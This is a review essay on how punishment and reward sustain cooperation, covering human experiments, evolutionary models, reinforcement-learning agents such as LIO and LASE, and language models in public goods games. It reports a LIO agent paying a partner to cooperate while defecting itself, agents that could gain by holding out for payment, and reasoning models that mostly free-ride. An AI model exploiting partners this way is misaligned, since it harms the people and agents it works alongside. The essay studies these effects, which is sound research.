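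In Haifa, few people fined only cooperators. About a third fined both those who gave less than they did and those who gave more. The paper calls them "norm-keepers" and finds more of them in Athens (55%) than in Boston (10%). However, someone who fined people at random would also fit this category, so the data don't establish the motive implied by the label.

Rivalry could also lead people to fine cooperators. In the sixteen-city game, a player who gives up 1 token to take 3 from someone else moves 2 tokens ahead of that person. Whether it also gets ahead of the group depends on the group's size. Among n players, fining one other player raises the punisher's payoff relative to the average of the others only if

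δ / (n − 1) > c

With a fee of 1, a fine of 3 and four players, fining someone lowers the punisher's payoff and the group's average payoff by the same amount. A player therefore has a reason to fine someone if they want to beat that particular person, but not if they want to beat the average.

The best evidence that people punish cooperators out of rivalry comes from changing how much a fine takes from its target relative to the punisher's fee. *Justine Effect* (Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier experiment that did this. When a fine took 2.5 to 3.3 times the fee, fines on cooperators made up 22% of spending on punishment. When fee and fine were equal, so that punishing could no longer put anyone ahead of the target, nobody fined a cooperator. Cooperators fined defectors about as often at both ratios. If the motive for fining cooperators were revenge or dislike, some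 people should still have done it when fines took less.

But rivalry doesn't explain why the most generous players would be the main targets, since they have already earned the least in that round. Kuběna and colleagues looked for such targeting in groups of twelve, because in a group of four it is hard to distinguish high contributors from the highest one. They reshuffled the groups after every round, which made it difficult to retaliate. Low contributors still received by far the most fines. Among players who contributed more than the median, however, the highest contributors in the group received an average of 0.31 penalty marks, and the others 0.16. The players who fined them were mostly free-riders and other low contributors.

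Psychologists call this dislike of people who make others look bad "do-gooder derogation". This motive may be less common than the experiment suggests. In most of the sixteen cities, antisocial punishment fell as the target's contribution rose, which fits better with players trying to push others to contribute still more than with do-gooder derogation.

Another possible explanation is conformity, with people punishing whatever is unusual. If so, cooperators should be at greater risk where most people defect. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024) tested this by varying how common defection was. Participants played 25 scored rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each with a new computer-controlled partner. For one group, 60% of partners cooperated, and for the other, 40% did. The researchers told participants in advance which choice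 was more common. After each round, participants could spend 1 to 3 points to deduct 10 to 30 from their partner.

Participants who had cooperated were more likely to punish defection when cooperation was common, as the conformity account predicts. But participants who had defected were also more likely to punish cooperators when cooperation was common, which is the opposite of what the account predicts. The difference was small, but it appeared in two experiments, with 544 and 495 people. In the second, the partners could not punish, so participants had no fines to avenge. Philippsen and colleagues suggest that defecting is more embarrassing when most people cooperate, and that some defectors respond by punishing the cooperator who made them look bad.

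Their result seems to conflict with the findings from the sixteen cities, which had the most antisocial punishment where cooperation was lowest. They reply that antisocial punishment may have caused the low cooperation. Unless players foresaw the fines, this can't be the whole explanation, because players in the cities that later fined cooperators most had already contributed less in the first round with punishment, before anyone in that game had been fined. The majority in the experiment was also only 60%, so the result does not rule out conformity where almost everyone behaves the same way.

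Finally, people may fine cooperators by mistake. In *The Impact of Cognitive Load on Cooperation and Antisocial Punishment*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) asked students to remember either a three-digit or an eight-digit number while they played ten rounds in changing pairs. Those with the longer number punished antisocially in 2.6 rounds on average, compared with 1.0 for the others. They punished free-riders in 1.9 rounds, compared with 1.5, a difference that could be chance. But the longer number also made contributions fall faster. A fine between partners who both contributed nothing counted as antisocial, so some of the increase in antisocial punishment may come from free-riders fining each other.

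Error and rivalry are the most relevant explanations for artificial agents, since neither requires feelings. Philippsen and colleagues' second experiment and the test with equal fees and fines also show that people punish cooperators even when no fine has provoked them, though the threat of revenge does discourage people from punishing free-riders.

### When models let anyone punish anyone

For years, most theoretical models avoided the problem by allowing players to punish only defectors. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* describes a common setting for these models, the optional public goods game. Some players, called loners, stay out of the game and receive a fixed payoff, which is higher than what players get if nobody contributes but lower than what they get if most do.

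*Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) found that the option to stay out helps costly punishment become established. This kind of model has four types of player, none of which can punish a cooperator: cooperators, defectors, loners, and cooperators who also punish. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* summarises the result as the population spending considerable time in cooperative states.

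Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The evolution of antisocial punishment in optional public goods games*, let cooperators, defectors and loners each decide separately whether to punish each of the three types, which gives 3 × 2³ = 24 strategies instead of four.

For example, suppose a population of 100 loners each get 0.5 per round. A program repeatedly draws groups of five, and players tend to copy whoever earns more. The game multiplies the contributions of those who play by the usual 3. If one player switches to cooperating, it finds nobody to play with and also gets 0.5. Because it does no worse than the loners, cooperation can spread by chance to a few more players. Once two cooperators are drawn into the same group, their pot of 2 grows to 6 and each makes a net gain of 2. Others copy them, and cooperation replaces staying out.

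Suppose instead that the loners fine cooperators, and that the fine and the fee for imposing it are both 0.3. The first cooperator meets four loners, loses 1.2 and ends with −0.7. Each of those four pays 0.3, but the other 95 pay nothing, so the average loner still gets about 0.49. Hardly anyone copies the cooperator, and the invasion usually ends there.

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator against loner, if loners don't punish | Cooperator against loner, if loners fine cooperators |
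|---|---|---|
| One player | 0.50 against 0.50 | −0.70 against 0.49 |
| 10% | 1.02 against 0.50 | −0.06 against 0.38 |
| 20% | 1.39 against 0.50 | 0.43 against 0.26 |

On these illustrative figures, cooperators do better than punishing loners only once they make up about 17% of the population, and they are unlikely to reach that share by chance. But loners save the fee if they leave the fining to others, so antisocial punishment has its own second-order free-rider problem, which weakens the loners' defence.

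Rand and Nowak found that when all strategies were available, punishment no longer increased cooperation, and selection favoured substantial antisocial punishment across a wide range of settings. The results of their experiments with people matched the model. They conclude that punishment mostly protects punishers from potential competitors. On this view, cooperators who punish defectors are a special case, where defending their own strategy happens to help the group.

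The result depends on who can punish. In versions of the game where defectors could fine cooperators but loners could not, selection favoured cooperation again. The assumption that loners can punish is therefore worth questioning, since someone who stays out of a fishery may have little contact with those who fish. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) also allowed every possible strategy. In its model, coordinated punishment could emerge from individual interactions, but antisocial and opportunistic players limited how long it lasted.

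### How learners come to punish cooperators

Independent learners can also end up fining cooperators, even though they don't copy successful strategies as these players do. The simplest cause is exploration, in which an agent acts at random and sometimes fines a cooperator.

As cooperation spreads, more of these random fines hit cooperators. Suppose an agent meets 95 cooperators and 5 defectors, and fines every defector and, by chance, 5% of the cooperators. It fines about five of each, so about half its fines are antisocial, even though it is 20 times as likely to fine a defector as a cooperator. The share of fines that hit cooperators is a poor measure of how well agents target defectors. Deterrence depends on how much more likely a fine is after defection than after cooperation, and that difference is still large here. Random fines mainly waste points, unless other agents learn from them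 whom to punish, as may have happened when Vinitsky and colleagues' classifiers kept training.

Rivalry arises if the reward depends on harming others, as it did in the apple-harvesting games. A designer can also create rivalry by scoring agents against each other. For example, an agent in a group of five might be rewarded for beating the others' average. With the beam that takes 1 point from its user and 50 from its target, this agent gains 50/4 − 1 = 11.5 from each hit, whatever the target did. If the fee and fine are both 0.3, the same agent loses by punishing anyone.

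An independent learner could learn that retaliation increases its reward, even without a desire for revenge. If a free-rider can see who fined it and fines that agent back each time, the punisher loses 0.6 instead of 0.3 and should learn sooner to stop punishing. The free-rider then saves 0.3 in every later round. To learn this, however, it has to connect the fee it pays now with the absence of fines later.

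Agents may also attribute a fine to the wrong act. Suppose a learner in the five-player game free-rides in one round and contributes in the next, and the four fines for free-riding arrive a round late. Contributing then appears to earn 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, a learner that counts only the current round lowers its estimate for contributing from 2.0 to 1.88 and leaves its estimate for free-riding at 2.4, so the fines for free-riding have made contributing look less rewarding.

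Dasgupta and Musolesi's deep Q-learners fined cooperators at first, but stopped once they had learned that only fines on defectors earned a refund. Without a refund, the fee for punishing gives learners as much reason to stop fining defectors as to stop fining cooperators.

### Which remedies work?

Hiding who imposed a fine prevents targeted revenge, but players in all sixteen cities still fined cooperators without knowing who had fined them. Letting players punish the punishers does not clearly help either. In a 2006 experiment by Cinyabuguma and others, adding a second stage of punishment reduced fines on high contributors in the first stage, but players misused the second stage, and groups were no more efficient overall.

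There is better evidence for explaining what a fine is for. *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* reports an experiment with 192 students in Valencia, who played in fixed groups of four and could retaliate. Some could attach a message to a fine, stating how much people should contribute and why. Others had to write a message to anyone they fined in retaliation. Either kind of message raised contributions and earnings, and having both was no better than having one. Players did not punish significantly less, although there were some signs that they retaliated less. This suggests that the messages worked mainly by telling people what the group expected, so an agent would benefit only if it could understand them.

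Evidence on reputation is mixed. The players in Valencia could track one another's behaviour across rounds, and the chance to retaliate did not lower their cooperation compared with earlier experiments. But Nikiforakis and Engelmann found in 2011 that when players kept the same identification number, they became much less willing to punish free-riders, and cooperation declined. Players can use a lasting record to identify free-riders, but free-riders can also use it to retaliate against those who punished them.

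Groups could use reputations to exclude people instead of fining them. In a simulation in *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nakamaru and Yokoyama, 2014), cooperation lasted if every member had to approve a newcomer, but not if anyone could join. Requiring unanimous approval gives each member a veto, though, which a free-rider who dislikes cooperators could use to keep them out.

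A designer can also set the fine no higher than the fee. In the experiment that Kuběna and colleagues describe, this eliminated antisocial punishment, and cooperators punished defectors almost as much as before. The change is easy to make, but each fine then deters less, so a group needs more punishers to stop a free-rider.

The largest improvement came from changing what contributions produce. In *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, Fatas and Mateu (2015) ran their experiment in Valencia because earlier experiments had found strong antisocial punishment in southern Europe. Groups of four students played 20 rounds without punishment and then 20 with it. Some groups played the standard game, in which a player with 50 units who contributes x earns 50 − x plus twice the group's average contribution. Others played a weakest-link game, which replaced the average with the smallest contribution.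 Flood defences work similarly, since the lowest section determines how well everyone is protected.

Suppose three players contribute 50 and the fourth contributes 10.

| | Standard game | Weakest-link game |
|---|---|---|
| Low contributor earns | 120 | 60 |
| Each high contributor earns | 80 | 20 |
| Each player earns if all contribute 50 | 100 | 100 |

In the standard game, the low contributor would lose 20 by matching the others, so a fine has to outweigh its interest in contributing less. In the weakest-link game, it would gain 40 by matching them, so a fine mainly draws attention to a contribution that is too low, and the fined player has good reason to contribute more.

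Players in the standard game again fined cooperators often, and punishment helped little. In the weakest-link game, antisocial punishment was rare, low contributors did not retaliate, and players punished less overall. Contributions rose substantially, and groups earned much more with punishment than without it.

The two sets of instructions differed by one line, so the difference in results almost certainly came from how contributions were combined. But the weakest-link game is closer to a Stag Hunt than to a strict social dilemma, since players already benefit from matching one another. Fatas and Mateu therefore show that punishment can work among people who readily misuse it, provided that free-riding brings no advantage. Designers should arrange tasks this way when they can, but they can't when agents harvest a shared resource, such as apples in an orchard or fish in a lake.

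## Does rewarding cooperators work better than punishing defectors?

An agent rewards another by raising its payoff, usually while lowering its own, to encourage a behaviour. Agents that can only reward one another cannot fine cooperators, but they can create the same incentive as a fine. In the five-player public goods game, a player gains 0.4 by free-riding, so either a reward of 0.5 for contributing or a fine of 0.5 for free-riding makes contributing the better choice. But because rewards go to cooperators and fines go to defectors, the payoff that agents give up to deliver them depends on how many there are of each.

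Suppose a share x of n agents cooperates, and each reward or fine costs c to hand out. Rewarding every cooperator costs nxc per round, and punishing every defector costs n(1 − x)c. With ten agents and a cost of 1, this gives:

| Share who cooperate | Cost of rewarding all cooperators | Cost of punishing all defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 9 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | 9 | 1 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 |

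*First carrot, then stick* (Chen, Sasaki and colleagues, 2015) borrows an example from the sociologist Pamela Oliver. If an arts fund needs donations from only 5% of the population, it can reward the donors by printing their names in a programme, but it would be silly to punish the other 95%.

### Moving value or creating it

These figures include only what the givers spend, not what targets lose to fines or gain from rewards. The effect on the group therefore depends on how much a reward is worth to its recipient.

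Suppose all five players contribute and each spends 0.3 units rewarding each of the other four. Without rewards, the group would earn 10 units.

| What each 0.3 buys | Each player spends | Each player receives | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fine (nobody to punish) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A reward of 0.15 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 7 |
| A reward of 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 10 |
| A reward of 0.9 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 22 |

When a reward only moves value from one player to another, mutual rewarding leaves the group's total payoff unchanged. But each player could still save 1.2 by giving no rewards, without losing anything in that round. *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* describes this as the same second-order free-rider problem that punishment has. The problem is more persistent with rewards, because a fully cooperative group has no one to fine but has to keep giving rewards.

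Rewards that create value raise a different problem, because a group can earn a lot from them even if they do nothing to increase contributions. In the last row, players could earn 12 units just by swapping rewards, without contributing anything to the pot.

### Rewards first, fines later

The first table suggests that it is better to reward while cooperators are rare and punish once they are common. Chen and colleagues worked out when an institution with a fixed budget should switch from rewarding to punishing. The institution can share the budget equally among the cooperators in a group, share the cost of fines equally among the defectors, or divide the money between the two.

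For the five-player game, suppose the budget is 1.25 per round and each unit spent buys one unit of reward or fine. A player that is deciding whether to contribute then faces these incentives:

| Other players who contribute | Reward for contributing, if the budget goes to rewards | Fine for free-riding, if the budget goes to fines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
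| 3 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

Contributing is worthwhile only if the incentive exceeds 0.4. Rewards are large enough when up to two others contribute, and fines are large enough when at least two do. An institution that switches from rewards to fines halfway can therefore make contributing worthwhile in every row of the table. Using only rewards or only fines, it would need a budget of more than 2 to do the same.

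Chen and colleagues proved that the best policy in their model spends the whole budget on rewards below a certain level of cooperation and on fines above it. The switch comes at 50% cooperation if a unit of money buys equally large rewards and fines, and earlier if it buys larger fines. Rewards alone were especially expensive for restoring full cooperation after a single defector appeared, costing 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as fines or the switching policy, because the institution had to keep paying all the cooperators.

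In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the switching policy kept its advantage when the players or the institution made errors. But the policy that produces the most cooperation does not always give the group the highest payoff. *The competitive advantage of institutional reward* (Dong, Sasaki and Zhang, 2019) finds that the incentive with the highest group payoff depends on how often group members make errors in their decisions.

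A similar pattern appears in models where the players hand out the incentives. In *Incentives and opportunism* (Hilbe and Sigmund, 2010), players can evolve to be swayed by incentives. When both rewards and fines were available, the population ended up punishing defectors. Chen and colleagues cite this model as evidence that rewards help cooperation get started among defectors.

Rewards can also help establish a punishment fund, which does not benefit its first contributor. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (2015) models a population that cycles endlessly between cooperating, defecting and staying out of the game unless some players pay into a reward fund. These players spread and almost take over, before players who pay into a punishment fund replace them.

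### Why the order may differ for learners

In these models, strategies spread when they earn more, so one well-rewarded cooperator can lead others to cooperate. An independent learner doesn't copy others, so it discovers a reward for contributing only if it contributes itself, whereas it discovers a fine for free-riding as soon as it free-rides.

The Q-learner from the five-player game shows how large this difference can be. It values contributing at 2.0 and free-riding at 2.4, and its learning rate is 0.1. If the other four players each reward contributions with 0.3, contributing brings 3.2. The learner's estimate for contributing rises to 2.12, 2.23, 2.33 and 2.41, so it prefers contributing after four rewarded contributions. If the others instead fine free-riding 0.3 each, it also needs four fined rounds to change its preference, but it gets those in four rounds because it is already free-riding.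 If it tries contributing at random only once in 20 rounds, it takes about 80 rounds to collect the four rewards, and the group loses 2 units in nearly every one of those rounds.

The rewards must also continue. After one unrewarded contribution, the estimate falls from 2.41 to 2.37, and the learner goes back to free-riding. If the fines stop instead, the learner keeps contributing until it next happens to try free-riding.

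The effect of a threat that nobody carries out can therefore fade, though more slowly than the effect of a reward that stops. Punishers may also lose the habit of punishing, as Vinitsky and colleagues' agents may have. Regular rewards maintain both the habit of cooperating and the habit of rewarding it. For such learners, fines may work better for starting cooperation and rewards for maintaining it, which is the opposite of Chen and colleagues' advice. That depends on how much the agents explore and on whether the rewards create enough value to justify giving them indefinitely.

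### Learning how much to pay

The agents that give the rewards have to learn too. The simplest design adds a "give reward" action to the agent's usual actions. The giver immediately loses some of its own reward, but its partner may take many episodes to change its behaviour. Standard reinforcement learning connects an action only with what follows in the same episode.

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* gets around this with an agent called LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others). Besides its ordinary policy, a LIO agent has a neural network that sets a payment to each of the others, based on what it sees and what they do. It learns these payments in four steps:

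1. The agents play an episode, and each recipient receives the payments on top of its reward from the game.
2. The recipient updates its policy as any learner would: θ′ = θ + β∇R. Here θ stands for the settings of its policy, R for its return including payments, and β for its learning rate.
3. The agents play another episode with the updated policies.
4. The giver adjusts the settings η of its payment network to increase J(θ′) − αL(η), where J is its own return from the game in the new episode, L is what it paid in the first one, and α is the weight on that cost.

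To make the adjustment, the giver needs to know how a change in payment affects J. It uses the chain rule:

∂J/∂η = (∂θ′/∂η) × (∂J/∂θ′)

The first factor is how much the reward changes what the recipient learns, and the second is how much that change benefits the giver.

The paper tests this in a game called Escape Room. In the two-player version, an agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but the door opens only if the other agent pulls a lever. An agent loses 1 if it pulls the lever, or if it goes to the door when nobody pulls the lever.

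Suppose the recipient pulls the lever half the time, and the giver always goes to the door and pays 1, just enough to cover the recipient's cost. The giver tries raising the payment by 0.1. If the recipient's policy has a single setting and β is 1, the recipient's next learning step makes it about 0.6 percentage points more likely to pull the lever. The giver is 11 points better off when the recipient pulls the lever, so the giver gains 0.07 on average. The extra payment costs the giver 0.05 on average, because it pays only half the time. If α is also 1, the giver therefore raises the payment.

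If β were 0.1 instead, the gain would be only 0.007 and the giver would cut the payment. Yet training the recipient to pull the lever every time would eventually be worth 5.5 points per episode, before subtracting payments. LIO accounts for only one learning step, so it can miss this longer-term gain. The paper lists longer-term effects as an open problem, along with the risk that the cost drives payments to zero before they have a measurable effect.

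LIO agents came close to the best possible total in Escape Room, which is 9 with two players and 8 with three players, two of whom have to pull the lever. Ordinary learners either stayed put or rushed to the door, and ended with a negative total. Learners with a "give reward" action sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs. LIO normally has direct access to how the others learn. A version that had to estimate its partners' policies also solved both games, but more slowly.

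### Paying somebody to clean the river

In a two-agent version of Cleanup, the river-cleaning game, one LIO agent specialised in cleaning, while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected more than ordinary learners or inequity-averse agents did, and almost as much as agents that a central program trained to maximise their joint reward.

Fines had achieved little in this game, but a reward for cleaning targets the behaviour the group needs. During much of training, the harvester gave its partner a larger reward for cleaning successfully than for firing the cleaning beam and missing, so the partner could learn the difference.

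After 40,000 episodes, however, the harvester was also rewarding misses. The paper suggests that it may have forgotten the difference because its partner no longer missed. So agents that give rewards can also lose the ability to tell good behavior from bad when everyone behaves well, even while they are still giving rewards. The paper's Escape Room results suggest that they can keep this ability if agents continue to explore enough.

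LIO does not always lead to fair cooperation. Two LIO agents learned to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But when one was paired with an ordinary learner, it paid the learner to cooperate while defecting itself. The pair's total was about −3, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation. Like the tagging beam, payments can help an agent take advantage of others.

It also matters whether agents give rewards out of their own. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, point out that the rewards a LIO agent gives are not deducted from its own reward. The amount it gives counts against it when it learns how much to give, but not when it learns its ordinary policy. The recipient learns from what it is given as extra reward. This changes the original game, so LIO's success is weaker evidence for rewards that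 agents must give out of their own.

### Gifts that come out of the giver's reward

In zero-sum gifting, the giver loses exactly what the others gain. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, developed a version of a method that Lupu and Precup had introduced in 2020. Each of N agents chooses a gift g, which the program divides equally among the others. Agent i's payoff therefore changes by

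−gᵢ + (sum of the other agents' gifts) / (N − 1)

An agent's own gift does not affect what it receives, so in a game played once it always does better to give nothing. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues prove that adding gifting does not change the game's pure-strategy equilibria, and that no one gives anything in them. Gifting of this kind therefore cannot make cooperation an equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

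Letting agents give each other gifts could affect which equilibrium they reach when there are several. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues tested this with deep Q-learners in a Stag Hunt. Players earn 2 each if both hunt, and a player that forages earns 1 whatever the other does. A player that hunts alone gets −2, −6 or −10, depending on the version. Hunting is therefore the better choice only if the other player hunts with a probability above about 75%, 88% or 92%, so learners that start out acting at random tend to settle on foraging. The deep Q-learners ended up hunting together more often when they could give gifts early in training.

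The researchers' explanation, that gifts reduce the risk of hunting, is less certain than the result. A gift softens the loss from a failed hunt, but it would have added just as much to the payoff from foraging, because the giver doesn't make it conditional on what the recipient does. Conditional gifts are possible in repeated games, and the researchers note that these games can have new equilibria in which one agent's behaviour depends on whether it receives a gift.

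### Rewarding agents that do better than expected

Kong and colleagues made gifts depend on what the recipient does. Their method, LASE (Learning to balance Altruism and Self-interest based on Empathy), has each agent give away a share of its own reward. Agent i gives agent j the share

w = (Q for what j did − expected Q over what j might have done) / ((N − 1) × (highest Q − lowest Q))

Q is agent i's estimate of its own long-term reward, with everyone else's actions held fixed. Agent i computes the expected value by predicting how likely j was to take each action, using a network that estimates what j can see. If w is negative, i gives j nothing. Kong and colleagues call w a measure of j's friendliness and describe the method as a computational model of empathy.

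In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 1.2 and the cooperator gets −0.2. For simplicity, Q here is the payoff from a single round. Suppose agent i cooperates and thinks j is equally likely to cooperate or defect, so i expects 0.4. If j cooperates, i gets 1 and gives away a share of (1 − 0.4)/1.2 = 0.5. If i had been 90% sure that j would cooperate, the share would have been only 0.1.

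With two actions, the share is 1 minus the predicted probability of the friendlier action. Gifts become smaller as cooperation becomes more predictable, so a cooperative group gives away much less than it would under a fixed reward. But this also weakens the incentive to cooperate. If both agents predict each other accurately, cooperating in this example yields more reward than defecting only when each cooperates less than five sixths of the time.

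This fits Kong and colleagues' analysis, in which LASE agents cooperate more than half the time in the prisoner's dilemma, but not always. In the Stag Hunt, where cooperators need no gifts once they trust each other, the agents always cooperate. Kong and colleagues also report that LASE beat rival methods in several grid games, including Cleanup and the Coin Game, and that it adapted to different kinds of partner, giving no gifts to an agent that always defects.

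### When people can do either

In an experiment with people, *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods* (Sefton, Shupp and Walker, 2007) defined a reward as a transfer from one player to another, while a sanction cost both players money. Chen and colleagues count this among the experiments in which punishment was better than rewards at preventing complete free-riding. Players in these experiments tended to reward cooperators at first and then turn to punishing defectors. Chen and colleagues' policy follows the same order, but it switches once cooperation has become common, whereas people switched because contributions were falling.

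In *Winners don't punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues asked whether punishment helps when people can already respond to one another by cooperating or defecting. They had 104 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs, with a 75% chance of another round after each one. A player could cooperate by paying 1 to give the other 2 or 3, depending on the version, or defect by taking 1 from the other. In half the experiments, a player could instead pay 1 to make the other lose 4.

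A cooperative move adds 1 or 2 units to the pair's total, defection adds nothing, and punishment destroys 5. The average payoff therefore follows from how often people made each move:

| Version | Cooperation | Punishment | Calculated average payoff per player per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give 2, no punishment | 21.2% | – | 0.21 |
| Give 2, punishment allowed | 52.4% | 7.6% | 0.14 |
| Give 3, no punishment | 43.0% | – | 0.86 |
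| Give 3, punishment allowed | 59.7% | 5.8% | 0.90 |

Dreber and colleagues found that punishment more than doubled cooperation in the first version of their experiment, but a few fines were enough to cancel the gain in payoff. Average payoffs with and without punishment did not differ significantly in either version. The highest earners tended to respond to defection by defecting, while the lowest earners tended to respond by punishing.

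*When Punishment Pays* (2013) objects that this is weak evidence about punishment in groups. Two players can already punish each other by refusing to cooperate. In a larger group, withholding a contribution hurts everybody, so a fine has the advantage of hurting only the free-rider. Players in this experiment also had to give up the chance to cooperate to punish someone, whereas in most public goods experiments they can do both.

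*The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) supports the narrower conclusion about pairs. In the experiment, some players had more power to punish than others. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating when their partner cooperated. Adding punishment brought no further benefit and sometimes provoked retaliation.

### Rewards in a group of four

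*Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation* (Rand, Dreber and colleagues, 2009) compared reward and punishment among 192 people, who played a public goods game in fixed groups of four. The game lasted 50 rounds, but players weren't told how many there would be. Each player had 20 units per round, and the experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.6. After each round, players in some groups could reward one another, punish one another, or choose between the two. Players kept the same identities throughout, so they could respond to particular people over time.

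| Groups | Number | Contributions from first to last round | Average earnings in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tool | 16 | Fell | Lowest |
| Punishment only | 10 | No significant change | Higher |
| Rewards only | 11 | Rose | Highest, about equal with groups that had both |
| Both | 11 | Rose | Highest, about equal with groups that had only rewards |

Rewards kept contributions as high as punishment did and left people with more money. Over time, people rewarded more and punished less. Among groups that could do both, those more likely to reward good contributors contributed and earned more. Those more likely to punish low contributors did not contribute more and earned slightly less, although the difference in earnings could be due to chance.

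But the rewards in this experiment created value, so players could earn extra money from them. When Rand and colleagues measured each group's earnings as a percentage of the most it could have earned, they found no significant difference between rewards and punishment. The groups with rewards earned more largely because there was more to earn. The researchers also say they don't know whether people would have rewarded each other just as much without a public goods game. The comparison among groups with both tools covers only eleven groups, and people who were already cooperating may have been more inclined to reward.

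Rand and colleagues say that rewards were largely ineffective in earlier experiments that made it hard to respond to the same person again. At least two features of their own experiment may therefore have helped rewards: participants had fixed identities, and gifts were worth more to the recipient than they cost the giver. Repeating the experiment with fixed identities but rewards that only transfer money would help separate the two effects. Running the experiment in Boston favoured punishment, because the city had the least antisocial punishment of the sixteen that Herrmann and colleagues studied. Rand and colleagues expect punishment to do worse in places where people often fine cooperators.

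### Paying those who hold out

Rewards, unlike fines, can teach agents to withhold cooperation until they are paid. An agent that pays only when payment changes behaviour, as LIO learns to do, has no reason to pay anyone who would cooperate anyway. Suppose four players always contribute and the fifth contributes only when paid. The fifth player loses only 0.4 by contributing, but its contribution is worth 0.6 to each of the others, or 2.4 in total. The others are better off paying it anything up to 2.4, so it can hold out for much more than 0.4. If they learn that holding out earns more, they may also stop contributing for free.

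LASE is vulnerable to a milder form of this. In the prisoner's dilemma, a LASE agent that cooperates and correctly predicts how often its partner will cooperate gives most, on average, to a partner that cooperates half the time. That partner gets a gift of 0.5 in half the rounds, while a partner that always cooperates gets nothing because the agent already expects it to cooperate. In both cases, the method rewards behavior that is better than the giver expected, so an agent can gain by keeping expectations low.

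Fines do not reward agents for holding out, and Tang and colleagues consider it an advantage that punishment needs no extra resources for rewards. But an agent can still wait for the punishers to give up, as a constant defector could under Tang and colleagues' method. Each punishment also destroys payoff and can provoke retaliation.

None of these learning experiments let agents both reward and punish others by giving up the same number of points. The closest is probably Tang and colleagues' comparison of their punishment method with D3C, whose agents mix their rewards and could also punish. The punishment method did better in all four games, but D3C's agents also had to learn when to punish, so this doesn't show that punishment works better than mixing rewards. The Cleanup results are also hard to compare, because Hughes and colleagues' five agents could give up 1 point to take 50 from a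 target, while two LIO agents could give each other at most 2 points per step.

A fair test would use both Harvest and Cleanup, let the same agents either raise or lower another agent's reward by the same amount for the same fee, and count all rewards, fines and fees in the collective return. Fines would probably work better in Harvest, where agents only need to avoid overharvesting, and rewards in Cleanup, where some agents have to learn to clean the river.

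## Do language-model agents punish as people do?

Researchers have also had language models play the games that economists designed for people. A program writes out the rules, the agent's options and the history so far, and the model replies in text, for instance with the number of tokens it will contribute. In most of these experiments, the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) stay fixed, so an agent's behavior changes between rounds only because its prompt contains more history.

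Punishment can therefore affect a language model in ways it cannot affect a Q-learner. The Q-learner in the five-player game stopped free-riding only after four rounds of fines. If its prompt says that others can fine it, a language model can contribute from the first round, as a person might. But it loses any lesson that is no longer in its prompt. Its training data may also describe the experiments with people, so an agent that punishes free-riders may be responding to the game or reproducing their results.

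Selection can partly replace learning. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) found that various social norms can emerge when agents interact repeatedly and a program selects among the agents from one generation to the next.

### A choice between two groups

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the experiments in *Corrupted by Reasoning* between January and March 2025. Seven copies of the same model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, each agent joined a group with sanctions or one without. It then contributed up to 20 tokens to its group's pot, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among the group's members.

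Agents also have 20 extra tokens per round, which members of the group with sanctions can spend on one another. A token spent on a reward gives the recipient 1 token, and a token spent on punishment takes 3 from the target. Agents cannot talk, they get new labels every round, and they see only the last five rounds. The prompt gives them no goal.

If all seven agents join the same group, an agent that keeps its 20 tokens receives 20 × 1.6 / 7 = 4.6 fewer tokens from the pot, so it gains 15.4. The other six can cancel this gain by spending one token each, which takes 18 tokens from the free-rider.

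| Player | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free-riding (5 tokens or fewer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
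| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |
| People, in a 2006 experiment with the same design | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 | Near 0% by the end |

The researchers ran each model five times, except where the table lists a different number. The bottom five models in the list are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed between 27% and 63% of their tokens, compared with 69% to 94% for the other four. But o3-mini contributed more as the amount of reasoning increased, although the highest setting had only one run.

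People punished more often than they rewarded. Every model did the reverse, and GPT-4o's ratio of punishments to rewards rounded to 0.00. The models that contributed most therefore reached human levels of cooperation with little punishment.

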